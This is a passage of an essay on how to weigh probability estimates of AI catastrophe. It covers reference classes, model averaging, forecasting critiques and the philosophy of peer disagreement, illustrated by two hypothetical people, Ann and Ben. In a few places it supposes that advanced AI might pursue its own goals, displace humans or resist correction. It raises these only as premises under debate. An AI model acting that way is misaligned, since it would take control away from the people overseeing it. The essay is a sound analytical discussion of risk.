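Even the chances in the second column require judgment. No new technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, but a list of major technologies might have only 50 entries. If the true rate were 2%, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 cases. Anyone who says 0.1% must be relying partly on what they know about how the technologies work. The record of warnings also requires judgment, because people may have prevented some of the predicted disasters by heeding the warnings. Many warnings were about new technologies, so the first and third classes overlap and their weights partly count the same history twice.

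The weight of each class should depend on causal similarity, meaning how far the causes of its outcomes would also operate with AI. People design technologies, test them and can usually withdraw them, and much of this is true of AI. When humans reached new continents, many large animals died out because humans hunted them and took over their land, which didn't require hating them. Highly capable AIs with their own goals might displace people in a similar way, though people design AIs, train them and can check their behaviour first, which those animals couldn't do with humans. Ann and Ben's claim assumes rapid progress, so the comparison with species deserves more weight than it would for the AI of 2026.

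Judging causal similarity requires some theory of the causes, so the weights already depend on the inside view. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, for example, Hanson complained that he had tried to explain his growth transitions by their deeper causes, yet Yudkowsky kept calling the pattern a surface similarity.

Suppose Ben cuts the weight of the species class from 0.2 to 0.05 and scales up the other two to compensate, giving technologies about 0.59 and warnings about 0.36. The combined estimate falls from 8.4% to 2.4%. Nothing else in the table has nearly as much effect. Even a tenfold increase in the chance for new technologies would raise the original estimate by less than half a percentage point. Ann and Ben could therefore debate the safety record of aircraft and nuclear power for years without getting closer to agreement. They should instead discuss whether advanced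 AI is much like a more capable species, since that is where they disagree.

The table doesn't produce either Ann's 90% or Ben's 0.1%. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest entry, so Ann would reach only 40% even if she put all the weight on species. To get to 90%, she needs another argument that AI is more dangerous to us than we were to other species. To get to 0.1%, Ben would have to put all the weight on new technologies. Even if he thought the other two classes carried no risk, he could give the species class a weight of no more than 0.0025. He would have to be almost certain that the comparison with species is worthless, and "AI is just a technology" is a weak reason for that much certainty.

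### What the weights mean

A weight of 0.2 can naturally be read as a 20% chance that the species class is the right one. Bayesian model averaging, a standard statistical method, treats weights this way. It starts with a probability that each model is the true one, updates those probabilities as data arrive, and averages the models' predictions. In theory this is the best way to handle several models, but in tests it often does worse than cruder methods. A 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues, which a commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed to, explains that this is because the method allows for uncertainty about which model is correct but still assumes that exactly one of them is.

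An ice-cream seller might have two models for predicting a day's sales, one using only the temperature and the other only the school calendar, when in fact both matter. If actual sales on a typical day are 1.1 times as probable under the temperature model as under the calendar model, then after 100 days the odds in favour of the temperature model have grown by a factor of about 14,000. The seller now ignores the calendar and runs out of ice cream on the first day of the holidays. Monteith and colleagues instead gave probabilities to different mixtures of models, so a mixture that used both could become the most probable. In their tests, this did better than ordinary averaging and the cruder methods.

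With AI there are no daily sales figures for updating the weights, and for a single prediction from fixed weights the two methods use the same arithmetic. They differ in how people should argue about the weights. If exactly one class is right, a convincing demonstration that AI is a technology rules out the species class. If AI shares some causes with each class, that demonstration doesn't rule out any of them, because AI can be a technology and also behave in some ways like a competitor.

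In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, the statistician Andrew Gelman prefers to build one larger model that contains the incompatible ones and everything between them. Using this approach, Ann and Ben would ask how far AI will pursue its own goals and how easily people will be able to stop it, instead of asking whether it is "like a species".

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

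One large and doubtful number can still dominate an average. In the table, the species class has a fifth of the weight but supplies 96% of the result. Karnofsky discussed this problem in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). In sequence thinking, a person uses a single model of the world, breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain, however extreme its conclusion.

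His example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might slightly improve the odds of colonising space. The sequence thinker calculates the lives saved per dollar by each, then cuts the speculative space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead because the number of future lives at stake is so large. The cluster thinker does the same calculation but counts it as one point in favour of the space charity. The cluster thinker chooses the vaccination charity because it has the stronger organisation and the experts' support, and because charities of its type have a better record.

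Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it makes every assumption explicit. For decisions he prefers cluster thinking, because one missing or badly estimated step can make the result of a long argument badly wrong. He cites Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. The argument has ten steps, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of even one step is 1 in 100,000, his final estimate is far too high.

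Ann's case is probably a sequence of claims: AI will become more capable than people, it will have the wrong goals, nobody will be able to correct it, and so on. A cluster thinker might find no mistake in this argument and still give it little weight until some of the steps became less uncertain. Karnofsky also holds arguments with strange implications to a higher standard, a practice he calls "regression to normality".

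This seems to give Ben only limited support. Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which is different from more accurate beliefs, and he says explicitly that it doesn't turn speculative probabilities into very low ones. Ben could use it to justify lowering the weight of the species class from 0.2 to 0.05, but his estimate would still be 2.4%, which is 24 times his actual credence.

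### The argument that no estimate is good enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all such figures are too weak to guide governments. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished it in the autumn of 2026, when estimates like Hubinger's were in the news. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

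A forecaster can reason from past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it used for comparison, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

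A forecaster can also reason from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics then gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. But AI risk depends on technological progress and government, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of either.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a months-long tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The participants had tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly the sort of speculation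 anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a track record that demonstrates skill at estimating very rare events. Such a record might otherwise justify trusting someone's judgment. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions about different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and even there the difference is tiny. Under one common scoring rule, the average gap between their scores is roughly the square of the 1% floor, or 1 in 10,000. Luck makes the scores vary far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. Under another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

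These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters are answering different questions, which makes the comparison depend much more on luck. If both answered the same thousand or so questions about events with true probabilities below 1%, the better one would usually score higher. The cautious forecaster would expect about ten of the events to happen, and only about five would. Overestimating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They are still right that a forecaster's record on other rare events may be a poor guide to their accuracy on AI.

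They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because alarmed people are more likely to go into AI safety and forecasting. Another reason is that a popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the high end of their range. They acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but find them less persuasive. They also set those reasons aside on principle, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

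Errors in estimates this small matter a lot because, with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could justify stopping AI development altogether, while a 0.01% risk might not. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on developing AI and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

### Replies, and what the argument would mean for Ann and Ben

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses the pair of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a number can simply be a person's credence. But the pair accept that unique events can have probabilities in principle. They object that these particular probabilities lack support. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, adds that the public reasonably expects more than a feeling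 from an expert. If a financial adviser told you your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* because they let everyone see who predicts AI progress accurately, which vague warnings don't. This is a good reason to forecast the next few years of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but a weaker reason to trust anyone's estimate for 2100.

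Some forecasters are trying to estimate the risk of large AI disasters from smaller ones that people can observe, roughly as astronomers do with asteroids. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In it, AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why small disasters may not help much. AI has caused too few deaths to show a clear trend, and any trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people fear. A superintelligence may have much less in common with a chatbot than a large asteroid has with a small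 one, since asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics.

People who reject these estimates often still rank them, and if some estimates are better than others, we can't be completely ignorant about the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Yet she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would also choose the superforecasters' figures if they had to rely on any of the estimates.

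Aryeh Englander objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice in a comment on their newsletter, which was then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how they could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He also asked whether a policy that has to do some good when the risk is negligible shouldn't also have to do some good when the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised a separate case against restrictions, which they would need because unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low.

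If Ann accepted their argument, she couldn't expect a government to ban anything because of her 90%. She could still support measures that would be worthwhile even at 1%, and argue from particular dangers that have better evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics and catastrophic cyberattacks, both of which AI could make worse. She could even keep a private credence, since they allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. But their reasons for distrusting the public numbers also apply to hers, and a number with so little support shouldn't be as far from even odds as 9 to 1.

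Ben is more likely to quote them, and in an argument about a proposed law he would be entitled to. If the burden of proof is on whoever wants restrictions, he needs no number of his own. But a rule about who has to justify a policy gives him no evidence about what AI will do. His 0.1% has no agreed reference class or tested theory behind it either. He might reply that claims without good evidence deserve a credence near zero, as the claim about aliens does. That reply puts AI catastrophe in the same class as alien landings, although companies are spending heavily to build the AI in question and we know of no aliens preparing to visit. Ben would be playing reference class tennis again and would have to defend his choice of class against Ann's.

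## Deciding how much weight informed opponents deserve

Suppose Ann and Ben spend a month going through the case for and against an AI catastrophe. Each hears all of the other's arguments, and neither catches the other in an obvious mistake. They end where they began, with Ann putting the probability of catastrophe at 90% and Ben at 0.1%. But each has learned that an informed person can look at the same material and reach a very different answer. Philosophers have debated since the early 2000s how much this should change someone's estimate.

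### Epistemic peers and the restaurant bill

An **epistemic peer** is someone as likely as you to be right on a question, judged before you know that you disagree. More exactly, the philosopher Adam Elga says in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) that you count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think that, if the two of you disagreed about it, each of you would be equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. Other philosophers define peers by qualities such as intelligence, freedom from bias and familiarity with the evidence. A colleague could match you in all of these and still tend to get a particular subject wrong, so the qualities are best treated as evidence of accuracy.

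Whether someone is your peer depends on the subject and the circumstances. In one of Elga's examples, a friend can't think straight in hot weather. If you would have said beforehand that the friend would be wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, you should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong when you disagree on a hot day.

David Christensen gives the standard test case in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and add a 20% tip. One diner works out in her head that each share is $43, while her friend gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as they normally do. Christensen thinks the diner should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

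This is reasonable even if she is very good at arithmetic. Suppose that each of them gets the sum right 99% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 dinners, she alone would be wrong 99 times, her friend alone would be wrong 99 times, and both would be wrong once. If they disagree on all 199 of those occasions, she is right on 99 of them, which is slightly under half. Her 99% confidence was correct before she heard her friend's answer, but not after they disagreed, because they disagree only when at least one of them has made a mistake.

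Now suppose the friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can ignore this answer because, as Christensen explains, she has checked her own against the total and her friend evidently hasn't. That kind of check goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic. She would have rejected $450 on the same grounds if she had got it herself, so her reason for dismissing it doesn't depend on whose answer it is.

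### The equal weight view, premise by premise

Christensen and Elga both defend what philosophers call the equal weight view, or something close to it. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, separates a view of this kind into four claims:

1. Peerhood: the two people are in an equally good position to have an accurate belief about the question.
2. Independence: a reason for discounting the other person's opinion must not depend on the reasoning in dispute.
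3. Equal weight: each person should give the two opinions the same weight.
4. Import: evidence that one may have reasoned badly should change the belief itself, and not only one's opinion of one's reasoning.

Independence requires the diner to judge her friend's reliability without relying on her own answer to the sum. Otherwise, she could argue that the share is $43, that her friend said $45, and that her friend must therefore have made the mistake. Her friend could make the same argument with the figures swapped. The diner can still discount her friend for being drunk, since she could establish that without doing the sum.

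Elga supports equal weight with an example of repeated disagreement. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. They never learn the official results. If it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% confident of being right each time, then after 100 disagreements that person could expect to have been right about 70 times and conclude that they were the better judge. But their only evidence would be their own assumption that the friend had made most of the mistakes.

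The claim about import implies that the diner should not remain sure the share is $43 if she admits that she is as likely as her friend to have made a mistake. Christensen illustrates this with a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dose. The doctor then learns that someone has given them a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. Even if the doctor is among the 1% who still get them right, they ought to have a colleague check the dose before treating the patient, because they can no longer be confident in it, however good their reasoning was.

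Critics have mostly attacked independence. Justin discusses an editor, normally well informed about history, who tells a colleague that the Black Death never happened. The colleague surely shouldn't start doubting the plague. The natural reason is that she has overwhelming evidence it occurred, but independence seems to forbid her from using that evidence. One reply is that she has other grounds for discounting him, since people who deny something so well known are usually joking or have lost a bet. Justin prefers to narrow the principle so that a person has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question.

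Either repair would let Ann dismiss someone who denied that computers exist, but not the forecasters who say 10%, because well-informed people often give that estimate and mean it.

### When one side has reasoned correctly

The restaurant case leaves out the possibility that one of the two diners calculated the bill correctly. It seems unfair that she should have to lower her confidence as much as the friend who got it wrong.

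In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly bases his argument against the equal weight view on this asymmetry. First-order evidence is about the question itself, like the figures on the bill. **Higher-order evidence** is about how well someone has reasoned from the first-order evidence. Learning that you are exhausted or that a peer disagrees with you is higher-order evidence.

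In his main example, two peers share a large body of evidence that in fact makes a claim 20% likely. One of them reads it correctly and says 20%. The other badly overestimates its force and says 80%. The main views give them different instructions:

| View | The person at 20% should move to | The person at 80% should move to |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% |
| Extra weight for one's own opinion | between 20% and 50% | between 50% and 80% |
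| Right reasons | 20% (no change) | 20% |
| Total evidence (Kelly) | between 20% and 50% | the same figure |

The extra weight view lets both people favour their own opinion simply because it is theirs. Elga's horse races count heavily against it, and Kelly agrees with him on this. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has suggested something similar about politics and philosophy, where he suspects he must have an insight he can't communicate to equally able opponents. But if his only evidence of the insight is that they disagree with him, they have just as much evidence that they have one.

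On the right-reasons view, a person who read the evidence correctly may ignore the disagreement. Kelly defended a view like this in 2005. Christensen replied with an example about splitting a restaurant bill. If 17 expert mental calculators all said each share was $45, an ordinary diner who stayed fully confident of $43 would be behaving absurdly, even if $43 was correct. In his account, a person who ignores a peer makes a mistake even after reading the evidence correctly, and a person who also misread the evidence makes two.

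Kelly came to accept much of this. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to colleagues one at a time. Each of them independently declares it unsound. They are wrong, but the mathematician can't know that. The mathematician should become less confident, because nobody can be certain that their own reasoning is sound, and colleagues' reactions are evidence about whether it is.

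His later position, the total evidence view, is that both kinds of evidence count. In the example with 20% and 80%, the two opinions roughly cancel out and pull the answer some way towards 50%, but the original evidence still favours a low figure. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until they can swamp the original evidence.

Kelly also shows what can go wrong if the original evidence no longer counts. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. Under the equal weight view, their new credence is reasonable, although neither had a good reason for a high figure or learned one from the other.

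Kelly's view seems the most accurate of the four as a description of what a body of evidence supports, but it is much harder to use as advice. It implies that people should stay closer to their original opinion if they reasoned well, and Ann and Ben will each think they did. Kelly replies that someone who has truly recognised what the evidence supports has better grounds for confidence than someone who only seems to have. This may be true, but the person who is wrong can't feel the difference. Christensen imagines two people who can just "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, both extremely accurate but not infallible. When they disagree, each still has the experience of seeing the answer, but each should become less sure.

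The diners could redo the sum, but Ann and Ben have no comparable way to check their answers. Their shared evidence about AI in 2100 is thin, consisting of a few loose comparisons with past cases and a chain of arguments that nobody has been able to test. By Kelly's own reasoning, other people's opinions should count for relatively more when the first-order evidence is weak. But he adds that opinions count for less when people have got them from one another. He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. If a hundred people learned from the same few writers to fear AI, or from the same few professors to dismiss that fear, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of a hundred people who worked it out separately.

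Another, more relaxed position is that the same evidence can permit more than one reasonable opinion, so both sides can keep theirs. Christensen tests this with two doctors, one 65% confident in a diagnosis and the other 35%. The diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for the first doctor to tell the second that both opinions are equally well supported and then order the treatment anyway. Even if evidence does permit a range of opinions, the range would have to be enormous to include both Ann's and Ben's opinions, since their odds differ by a factor of about 9,000.

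### Does the equal weight view defeat itself?

Many philosophers who have studied disagreement reject the equal weight view. Someone who accepts the view should presumably count at least some of them as peers and become less confident in it. Following the view therefore seems to require giving it up.

Elga changed his position in response to this problem. In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), he accepts that a view requiring people always to move towards their peers' opinions is incoherent when applied to itself. He recommends moving on every subject except how to respond to disagreement. To show that this exception isn't arbitrary, he compares it to a consumer magazine that rates toasters, cars and consumer magazines, and always ranks itself first among the magazines. The editors can't consistently recommend one toaster while also recommending a rival magazine that recommends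 a different one. Similarly, a rule for forming beliefs can't consistently require people to follow a conflicting rule.

Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that this defence fails and the exception is still arbitrary. Dixon goes further in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, arguing that the view permanently undermines itself and that people should abandon it.

These critics may well be right that nobody can be fully confident in the equal weight view, but that would be of little help to Ann. Suppose she gives it an even chance of being correct and otherwise favours Kelly's view. On both views she should take her opponents seriously, though the two differ about how far she should move. To stay at 90%, she would need a view on which informed opposition has no weight, and such views give the wrong answer about the 17 calculators.

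### Does it leave people with no opinions?

Another common complaint about the equal weight view is that it would require everyone to give up their convictions about politics, religion and philosophy, because intelligent people disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness.

Christensen concedes that disagreement flourishes where evidence is poor or people respond to it badly, and that people ought to be less confident in those areas, including his own field of philosophy. But large parts of mathematics, science and everyday knowledge produce little disagreement among peers, so the equal weight view doesn't require less confidence there. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, also thinks it too pessimistic to assume that this view requires people to suspend judgement on contentious matters.

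The complaint is even weaker when the opinions are probabilities, because giving weight to other people's estimates doesn't require moving to 50%. If Ben moved to 5%, he would still have a definite opinion about AI, and many people would find it optimistic.

Elga himself replies that in messy controversies, opponents usually aren't peers. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They have already argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Each thinks the other got most of those questions wrong. Even if one of them sets aside all her reasoning about abortion, she will still expect her friend to be wrong about it, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to treat her friend as a peer.

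Elga considers the objection that she should treat the whole cluster of questions as one disagreement and set aside her reasoning about all of it. He answers that setting aside so much of her outlook would leave her with no definite opinion about her friend's reliability. The equal weight view would then neither require her to give up her convictions nor support them. He adds that if the two friends agreed on most of their politics and differed only about abortion and a few related matters, they might well have to give each other's opinions significant weight.

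AI risk is partly a tangled controversy of this kind. Ann and Ben probably disagree about whether AIs will pursue goals of their own, whether developers could correct a system more capable than themselves, how quickly governments would react, and how far to trust a long argument about something unprecedented. Each can say the other has been wrong about nearly everything relevant. Elga's account fits well as a description of how they regard each other.

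That argument fits Ann's other opponents much less well, since many people share most of her outlook and still don't reach 90%. The researcher Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about 50%, takes the danger very seriously. His figure is for a worse outcome than the one Ann predicts, so their disagreement may be smaller than it looks, but she can't claim that people like him have misunderstood the whole subject. By Elga's reasoning, she should count them as peers or near-peers.

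Ben's case looks easier at first, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration shared much of his outlook and came close to his number. But the organisers picked that group for its scepticism, so he should instead consider people who share his views on related questions, such as his distrust of speculative arguments, whatever they think about catastrophe. Some of them will put the risk at 1% or 3%, far above his figure.

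AI risk also differs from abortion because many of the related questions are factual, and some will be answered within a few years. Ann and Ben can find out which of them better predicts what AI systems will do in 2028 without settling what will happen by 2100. That gives them some shared basis for judging each other, which Elga's two friends may lack.

### Strong modesty

Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, defends a stronger conclusion than most philosophers do. He thinks people should nearly always believe what an idealised consensus of experts would imply, and give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. On this view, Ann's month of argument with Ben matters mainly because it adds a little to what the consensus draws on.

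Lewis begins with an argument from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who have shared all their reasons about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. Oliver knows only these two numbers, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on 60%. Over thousands of such cases, Oliver's policy would produce smaller errors than always leaning towards the same person. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do what Oliver does, since the right credence can't depend on which of the three you are.

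Adam may protest that, unlike Oliver, he knows how convincing the shape of the leaves is. Lewis replies that adjusting for this would count the leaves twice, because Adam's 80% already reflects everything he noticed. If Adam accepts the average of 60% and then goes back up to 70% because of the leaves, he gives his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's, although they have the same evidence and ability.

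Lewis separates two credences to avoid losing information. A person's **independent impression** is the credence they would have without counting other people's opinions as evidence, and their **all-things-considered credence** is the one they have after counting them. Adam can still say that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak to him while believing 60%. He should usually tell other people the 80%. If Beatrice moved to 60% and reported only that, a newcomer who averaged everyone's figures would count part of Adam's opinion twice.

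Most contrarians have an explanation for why the experts are wrong. Lewis asks them "How are you better?" and thinks the explanation usually fails in one of several ways. An expert group's poor record of prediction gives a critic no advantage unless the critic's record is better. The experts may be ideologically biased, but amateurs in the same field often have the same biases and know less. Even a fault that affects only the experts may not outweigh their other advantages. And a critic who is better placed than the experts may still face disagreement from another group, such as thoughtful outsiders who have studied the question. Lewis is especially suspicious of an explanation so sweeping that it leaves the contrarian with no peers.

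Strong modesty allows extreme credences when informed opinion is lopsided enough. Lewis himself puts the probability that cold fusion has ever happened at about 1 in 100,000, because scientists reject the claim so strongly. Informed opinion about AI is far less lopsided, so modesty doesn't allow Ben's 0.1%.

The method is weakest when someone has to choose the experts. Lewis gives the example of a person in the early 1940s who asks whether anyone will soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones. Explosives specialists would probably have said no, while the Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. To know which group to trust, the person must already understand enough of the subject to see that the question is about physics. Lewis concedes that such choices start to look like the inside-view reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace. He suggests checking whether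 people from one group change their minds after talking to the other.

### The case against modesty

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that how far to trust a consensus depends on what would happen to someone who corrected it. If a famous company's shares were obviously too cheap, thousands of traders could make money by buying them, so an amateur who thinks so is probably wrong. Nobody could get rich in the same way by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky believed the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, at enormous cost to the country, and he thinks what happened after the bank loosened its policy confirmed this.

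In his other well-known example, his partner had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box didn't relieve, so he filled their home with far more lights, which seemed to help. He hadn't found any study that tried this. A strongly modest person might have assumed that if such a simple idea worked, doctors would already be recommending it.

These examples show that a consensus can be wrong for reasons an outsider can identify without being cleverer than everyone in the field. They are weaker evidence that outsiders should often trust their own judgment over the consensus. On Japan, Yudkowsky sided with some economists against the officials, which is closer to choosing between experts than to overruling them. The lights were cheap and safe, so they were worth trying even if they had only a small chance of working. Lewis adds that for every famous maverick who was right, there are many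 forgotten ones who were wrong. The best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than right. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose occasional big successes pay for the majority of their investments, which fail.

Yudkowsky has also objected that modesty treats sound thinkers as if they were cranks. Dreamers usually can't tell that they are dreaming, but that doesn't mean people who are awake should doubt that they are awake. Likewise, a careful reasoner doesn't have to give up a well-founded certainty just because cranks feel certain too. The comparison works for someone who can check whether their certainty is well founded, but it doesn't help with the people who "see" prime numbers, or with Ann and Ben, who both feel certain and can't both be right.

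Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes widely about AI, defends the same cause in *You Have the Right to Think* (2017). He rejects the idea that people must show they belong to some qualified group before they may disagree. He thinks they should be free to look at the world, form their own view of it and act on what they find. Lewis agrees that somebody has to do this, since a society in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. He recommends that people pursue their own ideas as independent impressions but bet on the consensus. Mowshowitz has the stronger case on one point, that a person who never thinks a subject through will struggle to tell which experts are worth following. This gives Ann a reason to study AI risk, but it doesn't establish how much more weight she should give her own opinion than Irving's.

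Yudkowsky's question about incentives is the critics' most useful point here, and it makes the consensus on AI look fairly weak. No researcher loses money or a job for giving a bad estimate of what will happen by 2100, so the panel's 10% has far less authority than a share price. Ann and Ben don't lose anything for bad estimates either.

### A test for reasons to discount someone

Independence and "How are you better?" can be combined into a test that doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute. A reason for giving an opponent less weight passes if a neutral person who knows the field but has no opinion about the disputed claim would accept it, and if it doesn't apply equally to oneself. A reason the neutral person would reject assumes what is in dispute, while one that applies equally to oneself favors neither side.

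It helps to take the names off. If Ann shows a neutral friend the sentence "this person's salary depends on the answer", the friend shouldn't be able to guess which side wrote it. Here are some reasons that Ann and Ben might give:

| Reason for discounting opponents | Would a neutral person accept it? | Does it apply to the person giving it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: most AI researchers have hardly studied the long-term effects | Yes | No, if she has studied them closely |
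| Ann: AI companies pay their staff | Yes, to some extent | Yes, if she earns her living from AI safety |
| Ann: they don't see that such an AI would resist correction | No, this is in dispute | |
| Ben: people who fear AI are more likely to join the field of AI risk | Yes | Yes, if he relies on people chosen for their scepticism |
| Ben: they trust long, speculative arguments | Only with evidence that such arguments usually fail | Yes, if his own case for 0.1% is just as untested |
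| Ben: comparing AI to a rival species is silly | No, this is in dispute | |

Ann's best reason is that most AI researchers have given the subject little thought. The surveys support this, and it may well not be true of her, so she can give less weight to the average researcher's estimate of 10%. But she should then give more weight to people who have thought about the subject as much as she has, and many of their estimates are well below 90%. If she discounts them too, by saying they haven't faced up to the argument, she is again relying on the reasoning in dispute. She also ends up in the position Lewis warns about, where everyone who disagrees with her is unqualified.

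Ben's best reason for discounting the specialists' alarm is that fear draws people into the field of AI risk, and a neutral person would also give their alarm less weight because of it. But that reason doesn't apply to the median estimate of 5% among AI researchers who had barely thought about the subject. Ben could use Ann's reason to discount those researchers, saying that they know too little. He would then be discounting the specialists for their concern and everyone else for lacking it.

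The generalist forecasters are the one group Ben has left, and their measured record on short-term questions is the one reason he has for preferring them that a neutral person would take seriously. That reason applies to Ben only if he has a similar record. If he doesn't, he can reasonably rely on their estimates, but not count his own opinion as equally good.

Ann can still report her independent impression that the arguments look 90% convincing, and Ben can still report his that they look almost worthless. But unless they find better reasons than these for discounting their opponents, Ann's all-things-considered credence should be below 90% and Ben's should be above 0.1%.

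## Asking where one's own prior came from

When Ann and Ben run out of arguments, they could say that they started from different priors. If so, neither has made a mistake and neither has to change their view. How good this defence is depends on whether reasonable people can have different priors, and on what Ann and Ben would each have to believe about where their own prior came from.

### Aumann's theorem

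The defence matters because a theorem rules out most other ways for rational people to go on disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior who follow Bayes' theorem must have equal credences in a claim if their current credences in it are common knowledge. This holds even if they have different information. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

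In the strict sense used here, a person's prior is what they would believe before learning anything, so everything they have learned counts as evidence.

In a game based on one of Aumann's examples, a host hides a coin under one of four cups in a row, each equally likely. He tells Nadia which half of the row it is in, and he tells Tom whether it is under cup 4. Both know what kind of hint the other received. The coin is under cup 1, so Nadia learns that it is under cup 1 or 2, and Tom learns that it is under cup 1, 2 or 3. Nadia's credence that it is under an end cup (1 or 4) is 1/2, and Tom's is 1/3.

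Each can already work out the other's probability. Tom knows that Nadia would be at 1/2 whichever half the host had named, and Nadia knows that Tom is at 1/3 because he can't have heard "cup 4". They still disagree because Tom doesn't know that Nadia knows his probability. For all he knows, she heard "right half" and doesn't know whether he is at 1/3 or certain.

Now they talk:

1. Nadia says 1/2, and Tom learns nothing.
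2. Tom says 1/3, so the coin isn't under cup 4, which Nadia knew.
3. Nadia says 1/2 again. If she had heard "right half", Tom's answer would have shown her that the coin was under cup 3, and she would have dropped to zero. Tom concludes that it is in the left half and moves to 1/2.

They now agree, and neither has revealed a hint.

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, 2004) explains why this works in general. Suppose Nadia and Tom have finished talking, and it is common knowledge that she is at one number and he is at another. Someone who had Nadia's prior and knew only what is common knowledge would adopt her number, because Nadia has grounds for it in every situation consistent with that knowledge. Someone with Tom's prior and the same knowledge would likewise adopt Tom's number. But Nadia and Tom have the same prior, so the two numbers must be the same.

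### Which conditions fail in disputes about AI

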